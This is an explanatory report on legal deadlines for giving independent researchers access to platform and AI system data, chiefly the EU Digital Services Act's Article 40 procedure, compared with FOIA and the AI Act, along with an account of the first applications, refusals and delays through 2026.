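# Statutory deadlines for giving independent researchers access to platforms and AI systems

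## Legal rights of access for outside researchers, and the parts of a deadline

A statutory access deadline is a time limit, set by a law or under its authority, for giving outsiders access to data or systems that an organisation holds. Under such a law, the organisation, called the holder, no longer decides alone whether and when to give access. Often a public body, called the deciding authority, approves or refuses an application before the holder must act.

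Most experience with legal rights of access comes from platform, health and bank data. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online services, researchers can apply for internal data from the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under the European Health Data Space, researchers apply for a data permit, which authorises them to use health data for a stated purpose. Banks maintain a permanent interface through which a business can read a customer's account once the customer agrees. Outside testers still mostly get access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, by agreement with the developer. It is an open question what a legal deadline could do for alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

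### Access by goodwill, and its loss

Before the DSA, a researcher who wanted platform data usually needed the platform's consent. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, says in its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that access depended on the companies' voluntary initiatives, which limited what anyone could study. According to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025), access depended on goodwill or personal relationships, which favoured researchers in the United States with close ties to the companies there. People who worked without the platform's cooperation did so in a legal grey zone and risked retaliation.

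Twitter, now X, used to let qualified academics retrieve 10 million tweets a month for free and search the full archive, as Computing's *Twitter confirms* describes. In February 2023, under its new owner Elon Musk, the company ended free access. Nieman Lab carried a letter in which researchers put the price of the new enterprise tier at $42,000 to $210,000 a month. Researchers had previously paid little for a live sample of a tenth of all tweets, roughly a billion a month. The most expensive new tier offered a fifth of that volume at about 400 times the price.

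The letter also forecast that the change would jeopardize more than 250 projects. In November, drawing on a survey and nearly a dozen interviews, The Japan Times (2023) reported that researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies. Both counts include only projects that researchers reported, so neither shows what share of all Twitter research stopped.

Meta's closure of CrowdTangle was more orderly. Researchers, watchdog groups and journalists used the tool to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. On 14 March 2024 Meta announced that it would close CrowdTangle after 14 August. An update to *New Tools to Support Independent Research* (Meta, 2023) described the five months in between as time to finish current projects. Dozens of groups asked Meta to wait until at least January so that they could use the tool through the US presidential election (Ortutay, 2024,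 *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election*), but Meta kept to its date.

Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, which was open to academics and nonprofits but excluded most newsrooms. Meta called its new tools more comprehensive. Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool* quotes an advocate who had heard that some searches that once returned hundreds of results now returned fewer than 50, though nobody had measured the difference.

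Five months is decent notice for the end of a free tool, but it was no use to anyone studying the election, because Meta chose the date and nobody outside the company could change it. A legal right of access takes at least part of that choice away from the company.

Outside the EU, lawmakers are mostly still working on a legal right of access for researchers. Boutopoulou (2026) notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created powers to set up a framework for researchers, whose governance, funding and technical design are still undecided. In the United States, senators have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act.

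### Four kinds of outsider

Laws do not treat everyone outside the holder alike. What mostly separates outsiders is who picks the question.

Independent researchers bring their own questions. Article 40 of the DSA, which Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces, limits access to researchers who belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interests at stake, disclose their funding, can keep the data secure and commit to publishing their results free of charge. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, or the measures that platforms take against those risks. Each approval covers one project. Since each question is new, somebody has to assess each application, and that takes time before the data holder has to do anything.

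Article 37 of the DSA, in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the same large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must give the audit firm all relevant data, entry to their premises and answers to its questions, and the firm doesn't have to apply for this access. But the audit must address whether the company met its obligations, and the auditor's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Because the company pays for the audit, the article also bars the firm from charging a fee that depends on the result, auditing the company for more than ten years in a row, or selling it related services in the year before or after the audit.

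A regulator can also appoint an expert to investigate on its behalf. Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may have independent experts evaluate a general-purpose AI model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to source code and the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), as well as every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. These powers don't help a university group that wants to pursue its own question, because the appointed expert studies what the Commission wants to know. The expert must also keep the developer's secrets.

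Customers can consent to a business accessing their data, as when a budgeting app reads someone's bank account. The business has no research question, so no authority needs to assess a project, and access can run through a standing interface. Boutopoulou suggests that the UK's Smart Data framework could, in the longer term, let people pass their own platform data to researchers in a similar way.

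The distinctions matter when someone cites one regime as a precedent for another. A bank that answers in seconds through an interface it built years ago does not show that a platform could assemble a new dataset in a week. Similarly, an auditor's free access to a company's premises does not imply that an outside researcher with a critical hypothesis would get the same access.

### The parts of a deadline

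A hypothetical law gives the deciding authority 60 days to rule on an application and the holder 30 days after approval to provide the data. A researcher applies on day 0. On day 10 the authority asks for a missing document, which stops the clock until the researcher sends it on day 24. The authority then has 50 days left, until day 74, and approves the application that day. The holder's 30 days run out on day 104, when the researcher receives a login. Half the tables are empty, and the holder fills them on day 134.

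The authority has met its deadline, and the holder can argue that it has too, but the researcher has waited 134 days under a law whose time limits add up to 90. The reason for the extra 44 days depends on how the law defines each part of the deadline.

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from federal agencies. Although it is not a research law, it is a useful comparison because litigants have disputed the parts of its deadline in detail. The fullest account of those parts is Kavanaugh (2013), a federal appeals court's opinion in *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Federal Election Commission*.

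In the invented law, the clock starts at submission. FOIA's 20 working days start only when the agency receives a proper request, which must reasonably describe the records and follow the agency's published procedures, including those on fees. Under a rule like FOIA's, whoever judges whether a request is complete has some control over when the clock starts.

One part of a deadline is the party it binds. The hypothetical law sets two deadlines, one for the authority and one for the holder. Under FOIA, a single agency fills both roles. Where the roles are separate, a strict deadline for the authority does not make the holder respond faster.

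Under FOIA, an agency can extend its deadline by ten working days by written notice, but only if it needs to collect records from separate offices, go through a very large quantity of them, or consult another agency. To get more time than that, it has to persuade a court that the circumstances are exceptional, and a predictable workload does not qualify unless the agency is making reasonable progress on its backlog. The DSA's rules are looser. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lets the national authority notify the researcher of a new date, with reasons, in "duly justified cases", and does not limit how late that date can be.

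**Consequences of a missed deadline.** FOIA's sanction is procedural. If an agency misses its deadline, the requester can sue without first appealing within the agency, as is normally required. Courts have no duty to hear such cases ahead of others. Under the AI Act, the Commission must state the fines for refusal in its request for access. A law may also provide for a periodic penalty payment, which is charged for each day the obligation stays unmet and so, unlike a one-off fine, grows with the delay. In the hypothetical case, the holder would owe either 30 days of this penalty or nothing, depending on whether a login to half-empty tables counts as delivery.

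### Decision and delivery

The definition of a decision matters when someone tries to enforce a deadline for making one. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, asked the Federal Election Commission on 7 March 2011 for records that included commissioners' correspondence and calendars. The agency acknowledged the request the next day. Over the following weeks it agreed to hand over whatever it was not entitled to withhold, in batches, at some later time. CREW had received nothing by 23 May, when it sued. In June the agency produced 835 pages, then argued that its promise in March to produce documents was a "determination" made within the 20 days.

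The court rejected the agency's reading, under which CREW could not sue because it had not appealed within the agency, and could not appeal because there was nothing yet to appeal. Kavanaugh wrote that an agency has made a determination only once it has gathered and reviewed the documents, told the requester what it will release and what it will withhold and why, and explained how to appeal. The deadline keeps running if the agency says only that it will decide later.

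The ruling also made clear that the 20 days do not cover delivery of the records. FOIA requires only that the agency make them available "promptly", which Kavanaugh took to mean typically days or a few weeks after the determination.

The DSA likewise sets a fixed deadline for the decision but not for delivery. The national authority has 80 working days to decide, but Article 40 requires delivery only within "a reasonable period", and the authority sets the date in each reasoned request, its formal demand to the platform. The time limit for giving access to the Commission's AI experts is likewise set in each decision rather than in the regulation.

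The number can fairly be left out because a table that the holder already keeps takes far less work to provide than a dataset it must build from scratch, and any single limit would be too loose for the first or impossible to meet for the second. But without a number, researchers cannot know before they apply when the data will come. The law is also harder to judge, because an authority could decide every application on time while every applicant was still waiting for data, and published statistics that covered only decisions would not show the delay.

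A delivery deadline also needs a definition of what must be delivered. Under the European Commission's delegated regulation, a platform must supply the codebooks, changelogs and other documentation that a researcher needs to understand the data. It must also notify the authority within three working days of giving access, which creates a record of the date, though only the platform's own. The AI rules go further. The Commission can specify a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, and developers must ensure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation. Under similar wording, the holder in the invented case would struggle to claim that its login on day 104 counted as delivery.

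### When access is timely

A holder can meet every legal deadline and still deliver too late for the research to be useful. Access is timely if the result is ready when somebody can use it, so the latest useful delivery date is the date of use minus the time needed for analysis and publication.

Suppose the researcher in the invented case needs 60 days for the work and wants to publish before an election on day 180. The data must then arrive by day 120. Delivery by the legal deadline, day 104, would have left 16 days to spare, but the complete tables arrive on day 134, 14 days too late. A daily penalty might make the holder deliver faster next time, but it would not get this study published before the election.

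The date of use for findings about a product, including an AI model, may be its release, if the findings are meant to influence whether or how the company releases it. For an AI model, the date its developer replaces it also matters, because a warning about it protects few people after that. Later findings still have some value because the successor may share the flaw, but someone then has to show that it does.

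Researchers cannot time an application for access around an event they cannot predict. The Japan Times reported that X's restrictions hampered researchers trying to trace false information about Hamas's attack on Israel and the airstrikes in Gaza as it spread. An application procedure that takes weeks could not have helped them, even if the authority met every deadline. They needed to have access before the event. Article 40 of the DSA has a separate rule for data that anyone can see on a platform, which requires the company to give qualifying researchers access "without undue delay" and, where technically possible, in real time.

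## Applying for a platform's internal data under the EU Digital Services Act

Under Article 40, researchers can get public posts more easily than data that only the company can see, such as the results of its experiments on users. Paragraphs 4 to 11 cover this internal data and require a researcher to apply first to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises the DSA. If the Coordinator approves the project, it gives the applicant the status of vetted researcher and sends the platform a reasoned request for the data.

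The DSA left most of the procedure to a later delegated regulation by the European Commission. The DSA entered into force in November 2022, but the delegated regulation and the application procedure did not follow until 29 October 2025, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025).

### Who can apply

Anyone may apply, according to *Article 40 DSA*, a set of answers from the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán. To succeed, every member of the team must be affiliated with a research organisation. The definition of a research organisation comes from the EU's copyright directive, and Coimisiún na Meán thinks it may include civil society organisations that do scientific research mainly to support a public-interest mission. A freelance journalist with no such affiliation can use only public data.

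Applicants must also be independent of commercial interests, and disclosing such an interest does not satisfy this requirement. Article 8 of the European Commission's delegated regulation requires a declaration about interests relevant to the specific project, so someone who once did unrelated work for a company should still be able to qualify. It is less clear whether researchers qualify if the platform whose data they want paid for their earlier work. Coimisiún na Meán lists this question but answers only that the applicant must be able to demonstrate independence.

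### What the application has to prove

The applicant describes the data, the research and its funding, including grant applications still under review. The application must also show that the data, and the period for which the team wants them, are necessary for the research and proportionate to it. If the same data are available elsewhere, the coordinator checks whether the applicant has a good reason for not using that source. The European Commission lists poor quality and an unsuitable format as possible reasons, so a team that has found gaps in a platform's public research tool should document them before applying.

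Requests for personal data are subject to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The applicant has to name a legal basis for processing the data, either a task in the public interest or a legitimate interest, and a further one for sensitive categories such as health or political opinions. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* also recommends a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people in the data, even where the GDPR does not clearly require one. As evidence of security, the applicant can submit a letter in which the university commits to particular safeguards.

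Few academics could assemble all this alone. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, call the result "an institutional application with a researcher’s face". They learned this when Coimisiún na Meán rejected their early application, and they advise involving the university's data protection, security, data management and legal officers from the first day. If several universities take part, they also need contracts with each other and an agreement on who is liable if something goes wrong with the data.

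Some of the formalities can delay an application by months. Coimisiún na Meán assesses documents only in English or Irish, and Goanta and Iamnitchi failed to prove that they worked at a university because they had overlooked this rule. Each application covers one platform, so a team comparing five platforms has to file five applications, meet every condition five times, and wait until the last application is approved before starting the comparison. Under the Irish statute that implements the procedure, anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives false information in an application commits an offence (Law Reform Commission, *Digital Services Act 2024*, 2024).

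### What data a researcher can ask for

Recital 13 of the European Commission's regulation gives examples of data that researchers can apply for. A recital is an introductory paragraph that guides how a law is read but creates no duties. The examples include user profiles and networks, the content each person saw and how they reacted to it, the data a platform uses to personalise recommendations, and advertising data, including the cost per click. The recital also includes data on content moderation and, for marketplaces, the prices and quantities of goods.

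Two of the examples, A/B tests and changelogs, would be very hard for researchers to replace with data from outside the company. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a feature to different groups of users and compares what they do. If it assigns people to the groups at random, the results can show that the feature caused a change in behaviour, whereas someone who watches public posts usually sees only a correlation. A changelog is a record of changes to a system. If removals of some type of post double in March, a researcher can use the moderation system's changelog to check whether the company altered the system that month or whether the explanation more likely lies with the users.

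The list is open, so researchers may ask for other data. Because they have to describe data they have never seen, Article 6 requires each platform to publish and update a catalogue of the data it holds for these purposes. The European Commission wants the catalogue to include, in particular, data on the systemic risks that the company has identified in its own annual assessments. Data on risks that the company overlooked or avoided identifying may well be missing. Researchers can also request data outside the catalogue, but they have to guess partly at what exists, and it is hard to prove a need for data they can only describe vaguely.

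The coordinator also decides how the researchers will access the data. The platform may send them the data or give them access to a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where they can analyse the data but not remove them. Platforms must publish their preferred method for each type of data, but the coordinator can choose another. If it chooses a secure environment, it must obtain documents showing that the operator logs all access and provides enough computing power for the project. Article 15 bars the platform from restricting standard analytical tools or imposing its own deletion rules in ways that may hinder the research, unless the reasoned request explicitly allows it. Under either method, as Coimisiún na Meán notes, vetted researchers may not share the data with reviewers, so journals will have trouble checking some of the findings.

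### Who decides, and when the clock starts

The coordinator of the country where the platform has its EU base decides on the application. For most of the largest platforms that country is Ireland, as the Dublin law firm Matheson notes in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*. Researchers can apply to that coordinator directly or through the coordinator in their own country. The Center for User Rights, a German project that helps applicants, gives the example of a German organisation that wants to study a platform based in Ireland. The organisation applies to the German coordinator, which checks that the application is complete and forwards it to Dublin for the decision.

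The home coordinator adds an initial assessment, but it carries less weight than applicants may expect. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied through the Dutch coordinator and assumed that Dutch administrative law would govern their case. They learned that the Dutch assessment was a non-binding opinion and that Irish law governed the whole procedure.

Under Article 7 of the European Commission's regulation, the deciding coordinator must either send the platform a reasoned request or tell the applicant why it could not, within 80 working days of the application's submission. Researchers do not apply separately for vetted status, so there is no separate deadline for deciding it.

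The definition of an application in Article 2 includes one that a researcher submits to the home coordinator. On that wording, the 80 days start when the researcher files there, so any time the home coordinator spends on the file leaves less for the authority that has to decide. Coimisiún na Meán nevertheless encourages researchers in the EU to apply through their home coordinator, because it expects a high volume of applications. This makes sense for an authority with a long queue if the home coordinator works quickly and its assessment is good enough to save the Irish staff some work.

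Unlike the deadline in the US Freedom of Information Act, this one starts running even if the application is incomplete. Irish law lets Coimisiún na Meán demand further information by a date it chooses, but neither the Irish statute nor the delegated regulation pauses the deadline in the meantime. This makes little practical difference to the coordinator, because it can extend its own deadline if it gives the applicant reasons and a new date. The European Commission lists extra checks on transfers of data abroad and possible risks to EU security as examples of acceptable reasons, and a coordinator could presumably cite a late answer from the applicant as well.

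### The dates in the reasoned request

A reasoned request contains the date by which the platform must give access, the date on which access ends, the means of access and a summary of the application. Under Irish law, the researcher receives a copy and so knows when the data are due. Article 11 of the European Commission's regulation requires the coordinator to publish an overview of each request, but the overview need only contain the summary and the means of access, so other people may not know the dates. Anyone who wants to compare the delivery periods that coordinators set may have to collect them from the researchers.

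Neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation sets a maximum time for platforms to deliver data, so one coordinator could allow one month and another six months for similar data without breaking any time limit.

The end date can hurt researchers too. If a request gives access from 1 July to 31 December and the platform delivers the data on 1 October, half of the research period has gone, and the end date does not move automatically. Coimisiún na Meán says that the rules contain no express procedure for changing a reasoned request once the platform has it, except when the platform itself asks for an amendment. Researchers who need more time have to apply again, which starts another 80 working days. They also have to apply again to add a colleague or to use the same data for a second project. A cautious applicant would ask for more time than the analysis strictly needs, but would have to justify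 the longer period as necessary and proportionate.

### When the platform objects

A platform that receives a reasoned request has 15 days to ask the coordinator to amend it, and the coordinator then has 15 days to answer. Both limits are in Article 40(5) and (6) of the DSA, as Hannes Snellman reproduces it. They are in days, while the delegated regulation's limits are in working days.

The platform can rely on only two grounds: that it does not have access to the data, or that giving access would lead to significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. In either case, it must propose an alternative, such as another way to access the same data or different data that would serve the purpose.

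When a platform says it cannot access the requested data, the coordinator checks under Article 12 of the European Commission's regulation whether the platform has substantiated its reasons and whether the lack of access is permanent. An amendment to the request can be justified if the data do not exist or if encryption prevents the platform from accessing them. If the lack of access is temporary, a later delivery date seems the natural solution.

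When a platform cites a vulnerability, the coordinator weighs the likelihood and severity of the harm, and how far the means of access already in the request would reduce it. If a platform objects to sharing A/B tests because they reveal features it has not launched, for example, the coordinator could require a secure processing environment and a non-disclosure agreement while leaving the dataset unchanged. Under Recital 21, commercial considerations in general can justify changing the means of access to make security or confidentiality stricter, but they are not a ground to refuse access automatically.

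Because of the word "automatically" in the recital, the platform could still argue that no safeguard would be good enough in its particular case. But it would have to substantiate the claim under Article 12 and still give the coordinator a proposal for an alternative.

The coordinator's 15-day limit is firmer than its 80-day limit. The coordinator may ask the platform or the researcher for more information, but this does not extend the 15 days, and if the answer is late or incomplete, it must decide using the information it has. Neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation allows it to extend the limit. A platform therefore cannot delay the decision by replying slowly, but a researcher who misses the coordinator's email could have their data request changed without having defended it. The coordinator must inform the principal researcher of the amendment request, but it need not ask for their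 view.

A platform that disagrees with the coordinator's answer has five working days to ask for mediation. The two sides have 20 working days from that request to appoint a mediator and start the mediation, which can last at most 40 working days. The platform pays the full cost. The researcher has no right to take part, but the coordinator can invite them.

The platform cannot count on mediation to cause the full delay these time limits allow. The coordinator may decline to take part, and once mediation is under way, the mediator may end it early if either side asks. Any agreement still depends on the coordinator, which remains competent to decide on the amendment and changes the reasoned request only "where appropriate". If there is no agreement, its earlier decision on the amendment stands. A coordinator that considers the platform's objections weak can therefore skip the 60 working days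 of starting and holding a mediation. One with few staff may still prefer mediation to the risk of facing the platform in court.

### The time limits added up

The table shows the dates for an application submitted on Monday 1 February 2027 if everyone uses all the time available. The dates are not adjusted for public holidays.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit | Provision | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
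| Decide on the application | Coordinator | 80 working days, extendable with reasons | Article 7, delegated regulation | 24 May |
| Ask for an amendment | Platform | 15 days | Article 40(5), DSA | 8 June |
| Answer the amendment request | Coordinator | 15 days | Article 40(6), DSA | 23 June |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days | Article 13(1), delegated regulation | 30 June |
| Appoint a mediator and start | Coordinator and platform | 20 working days | Article 13(4), delegated regulation | 28 July |
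| Finish the mediation | Coordinator sets the limit | At most 40 working days | Article 13(9), delegated regulation | 22 September |
| Give access to the data | Platform | Date in the reasoned request, no maximum | Article 40(4), DSA, and Article 10, delegated regulation | Open |

An undisputed case takes 16 weeks to reach a reasoned request. A case that the platform disputes at every stage takes about 33 weeks (145 working days plus 30 calendar days). Extensions, court action and any new delivery period that the coordinator sets at the end would add more time.

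Only some of these time limits impose duties. The coordinator must decide within 80 working days and must answer an amendment request within 15 days. The platform's limits of 15 days and five working days are deadlines for exercising a right, and a platform that misses one loses the chance to object by that route. The platform's only duty in the table is to give access by the date in the reasoned request, which is also the only step for which the law doesn't set a number of days.

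### Whether the platform must deliver during a dispute

No clause in the DSA or the delegated regulation suspends the duty to provide data while an amendment request, a mediation or a court case is pending. Ireland inserted the data access procedure into its Broadcasting Act. Section 187 of the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009) obliges a platform to provide access once Coimisiún na Meán has issued a reasoned request, and it also makes no exception for disputes.

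A platform would have some arguments on the other side. When the coordinator decides on an amendment, it communicates a new period to comply "where relevant", so the DSA allows the first date to move. The European Commission also says that mediation has time limits to keep it from prolonging the access process indefinitely. That concern makes most sense if researchers do not receive the data during mediation. If mediation fails, the coordinator must notify the platform that the coordinator's earlier decision "shall be considered valid", which a platform could take to mean that the decision had no force until then.

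The duty probably continues unless the coordinator changes the date, because lawmakers would be expected to write down a suspension that would delay access for months. But the coordinator can remove most of the doubt. If it sets a delivery date at least 30 days after the request, it can answer any amendment request before the data are due. When it rejects an amendment, it can state in its decision that the date stands during mediation. Without that statement, a platform that waits for the mediator has at least an arguable defence.

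Platforms can also go to court, and Article 13 preserves their right to do so before, during or after mediation. Coimisiún na Meán points out that the DSA and the delegated regulation contain no express right for a platform to appeal against a reasoned request or to refuse it. A platform would therefore have to rely on national law. Matheson thinks a platform that believes a researcher is entitled to no data at all may have to challenge the reasoned request through the appeal routes in the Irish Broadcasting Act, within tight time limits. The amendment procedure would be of little use to such a platform, since a flaw in the researcher's qualifications is not one of the two grounds for requesting an amendment.

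The EU rules set no time limit for the court. A platform that wanted to withhold the data until judgment would presumably have to ask the Irish courts to suspend the request, and their decision would depend on Irish procedure.

### What an applicant can do about a refusal or a delay

If Coimisiún na Meán refuses an application, the applicant has 14 days to ask for a review. Section 189 of the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009) requires the regulator to appoint an independent person, who examines the decision "as soon as is practicable". This reviewer can only recommend that the regulator uphold its decision or set it aside and reconsider. The regulator may charge a fee for the review. Vetted researchers can use the same process if the regulator proposes to terminate their access because they no longer meet the conditions.

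Refused applicants can also apply again. If the team can fix the problem that led to the refusal, such as a document in the wrong language, a new application looks like the better choice, since it has a time limit of 80 working days and the review has no fixed one. A review is more useful if the team thinks the regulator misread the law, because a second application would probably meet the same objection.

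Applicants have much less protection against an authority that is late. The Irish review covers refusals and proposed terminations, so it is unavailable until the authority has made a decision. The delegated regulation does not treat silence as approval or as a refusal that the applicant could contest, and it sets no penalty for the coordinator. An applicant who has heard nothing after 80 working days can cite Article 7 and demand the reasons for the delay and the new date. After that, the applicant has to rely on the general law on public bodies, which in Ireland means asking the High Court for judicial review. The court could order the regulator to decide, but it would be unlikely to decide the application itself. The DSA has no equivalent to the right to sue that the US Freedom of Information Act gives requesters once a deadline has passed.

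If the platform is late, the researcher can complain to Coimisiún na Meán under section 201 of the Irish statute. Under the Law Reform Commission's text, the regulator can pass complaints about this part of the DSA to the European Commission, which can fine the platform. The section sets no time limit for handling the complaint.

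## What happened to the first applications for internal platform data

By mid-September 2026, more than ten months after the procedure opened, no coordinator had approved an application. The German coordinator, Bundesnetzagentur, announced the opening on 29 October 2025 in a press release, *Stronger enforcement of the Digital Services Act through data access* (2025), and promised a swift and effective review. On 27 January 2026, it told its advisory board that it had received nine applications. Applicants had withdrawn six, and Bundesnetzagentur had forwarded one to Ireland, according to the minutes, *Öffentliches Protokoll über die 7. Sitzung des Beirates* (2026).

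Coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most asked for social media data, and their topics included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. The next day, Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported that, according to a Commission official, no researcher had access yet but national regulators were getting closer after a difficult start.

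On 16 September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute that advises applicants, gave a talk in Hamburg. Bruns's notes on the talk, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), state that coordinators had still not approved any application for internal data. One listener's notes are weaker evidence than an official count, but coordinators must publish an overview of every reasoned request, so GESIS would probably have noticed an approval.

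An application that arrived on 19 May reached its 80th working day around 10 September, so the ordinary time limit had expired for all 49 by the time Weller spoke. None had been approved, so each had been refused or withdrawn, or was still open because the coordinator had extended or missed the deadline. The Commission's count does not show how many had each outcome. At least two were refused, one of them from a Dutch team. The other was among three that the German coordinator had forwarded to Ireland by June, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Bericht des Digital Services Coordinator* (2026). The other two of those three were still open.

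### A refusal within the time limit

The Dutch application is the best documented. It came from a team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two universities, including Goanta and Iamnitchi. They wanted to study how people earned money from political content on TikTok, for example through hidden influencer marketing and live streams, which seemed to have given some candidates an unfair boost in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Some of the data they requested, such as posts with a given hashtag, was public but hard to get through TikTok's faulty research interface. The rest was internal: how users shared posts outside the platform, which content they reported, and TikTok's guidelines for enforcing its rules.

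They filed on 28 October 2025, the day the portal became available, and received the Irish regulator's refusal on 19 February 2026. That was 78 working days later, excluding Irish public holidays, so the regulator met its deadline with two working days to spare.

The application failed on five of the seven conditions. The team submitted proof of employment in the wrong language and wrote too little about its independence from commercial interests, its data security, why it needed these data for this period, and what it could publish without breaching data protection. The other two conditions are disclosure of funding and a research purpose connected to systemic risks in the EU, so the regulator apparently did not object to the subject of the study.

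Two of the applicants had taken part in a European Research Council pilot project on implementing Article 40, and the team's plans for storing and protecting data followed standards that had won them research grants. Goanta and Iamnitchi think they misjudged the kind of procedure involved. A grant application is mostly a conversation among academics, whereas a regulator's decision can be challenged in court, so the regulator needs evidence that will hold up there. They also think they applied too early, before much of the guidance existed, partly because they wanted to test how the authorities would interpret the law.

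Goanta and Iamnitchi nevertheless defend the high burden of proof. They argue that the data could expose some of Europe's most serious vulnerabilities, and that as citizens they would be disappointed if researchers could get the data without strict safeguards. This is a good argument for demanding proof of data security and of the need for each dataset. It does less to justify a refusal over the language of an employment document, which the applicants could have fixed after one email. Goanta and Iamnitchi do not mention the regulator using its power to ask for more information. The application would have failed anyway because of its four other problems.

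Practice may have changed since then. According to Bruns, coordinators now go back and forth with applicants several times before considering approval. This is easier on applicants than a refusal on day 78, but it uses up the same 80 days, which makes an extension more likely.

The Dutch team received no data, but because of the deadline they got an answer in under four months, with reasons they could learn from. If they had sent a corrected application the next day, the regulator would have had until about 18 June 2026 to decide on it, roughly a year and a half after the election.

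### The request about Google's AI Overviews

An article from September 2026 said that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, was already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. This is almost certainly a mistake. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* reports only that the organisation sent a request to the German coordinator in the first week of the new rules. In a press release, its head of tech research, Oliver Marsh, said "we are today requesting data from Google". AlgorithmWatch could hardly have gained access by September if no coordinator had approved any requests.

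The German figures for June do not name applicants. AlgorithmWatch's request may be the one that Ireland refused or one of the two still open. It is less likely to be among the six withdrawals, because those applicants could use the separate route to public data. AlgorithmWatch wanted non-public data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the summary.

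Google's AI Overviews were already changing when AlgorithmWatch applied for data. In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch's staff easily got AI Overviews about the German government, several of which named Olaf Scholz as chancellor after he had left office. By late October, such summaries had become rarer for political topics. AlgorithmWatch could not tell whether Google was responding to a complaint filed by AlgorithmWatch and other groups. A researcher who waits a year for data on such a product also needs data from the earlier period, or the study will describe a different version from the one that prompted it.

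The organisation had made an earlier request on 17 February 2024, when the right of access was originally supposed to take effect. It asked for data about chatbots ahead of that year's European Parliament elections, but the procedure for handling the request did not exist until 20 months later.

### Expected demand and the Irish workload

The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, had prepared for a large number of applications. Between March and May 2025, its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) asked 116 researchers about their plans. Of these, 103 intended to apply within a year, and they expected to file a total of 602 applications. They expected to file 448 of them in the first six months, including 317 about services based in Ireland. After almost seven months, coordinators across the EU had received about a ninth of the 448.

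The gap is large, even allowing for the regulator's warning not to take its numbers too literally. The regulator had asked recipients to pass the survey on to colleagues, which probably attracted people who already cared about the subject, and respondents answered before the final rules or any guidance were available.

It also weakens the most obvious explanation for the delays, that all the applications end up with the Irish regulator. Ireland was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in 2025, including the seven that researchers in the survey most wanted to study. (The Commission has since designated more services, including ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).) But even if all 49 applications had concerned Irish services, the regulator would have received only about seven a month, and it has a dedicated team that includes academics.

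Each application may take a lot of work, and Goanta and Iamnitchi believe that the authorities are short of resources and that poorly prepared applications hold up the others. The first approval is probably also the slowest, because the regulator knows that a platform may challenge it. The Dutch coordinator, ACM, has a much smaller load. It says it decides on applications about Snapchat, Booking.com, AliExpress and Wikipedia. It had not approved any either, but one can't conclude much from that without knowing how many it received.

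The survey also suggests why so few people applied. When asked what might stop them from applying, 58% of researchers named funding, 47% the application process and 45% the compliance requirements. Only 39% had access to a secure processing environment, and 43% worried about legal, personal or safety repercussions from doing research on platforms.

In *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) describe a vicious cycle in which researchers often need data access to win a grant, but need a grant to pay for the time and legal help that a data application takes. In the Irish survey, a fifth of respondents said that their funding was still in progress or depended on getting the data. A faster decision on access would let these researchers apply for grants sooner, but they would still need money to prepare the data application.

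Some researchers had chosen the wrong procedure. The six applications withdrawn in Germany were two thirds of those the authority had received by January, and in all six cases the applicants could ask the platform directly for public data instead. The German coordinator did not yet know whether they were satisfied with what they got. They may not have been, since only two of the 27 researchers in the Irish survey who had used a platform's existing access programme had received all the data they requested.

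### Guidance that came after the applications

The first applicants had little official help. The Irish regulator published its FAQ in December 2025, more than a month after applications opened. It published guidance on the criteria and expected safeguards in February. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported this on the 20th, the day after the Dutch team received its refusal. In May the coordinators were still writing joint guidance. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, scheduled an event for 2 December 2026 to introduce researchers to their options, more than a year after they could first apply (Hunsky, 2026, in *AKOS*).

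Late guidance is a good explanation for why the earliest applications were weak. In December 2025, Pierri and colleagues had predicted that the first requests would be slow because researchers, regulators, data protection officers and platforms would not share a language or expectations. They wrote that researchers think about method and academic independence, while officials worry more about legal liability.

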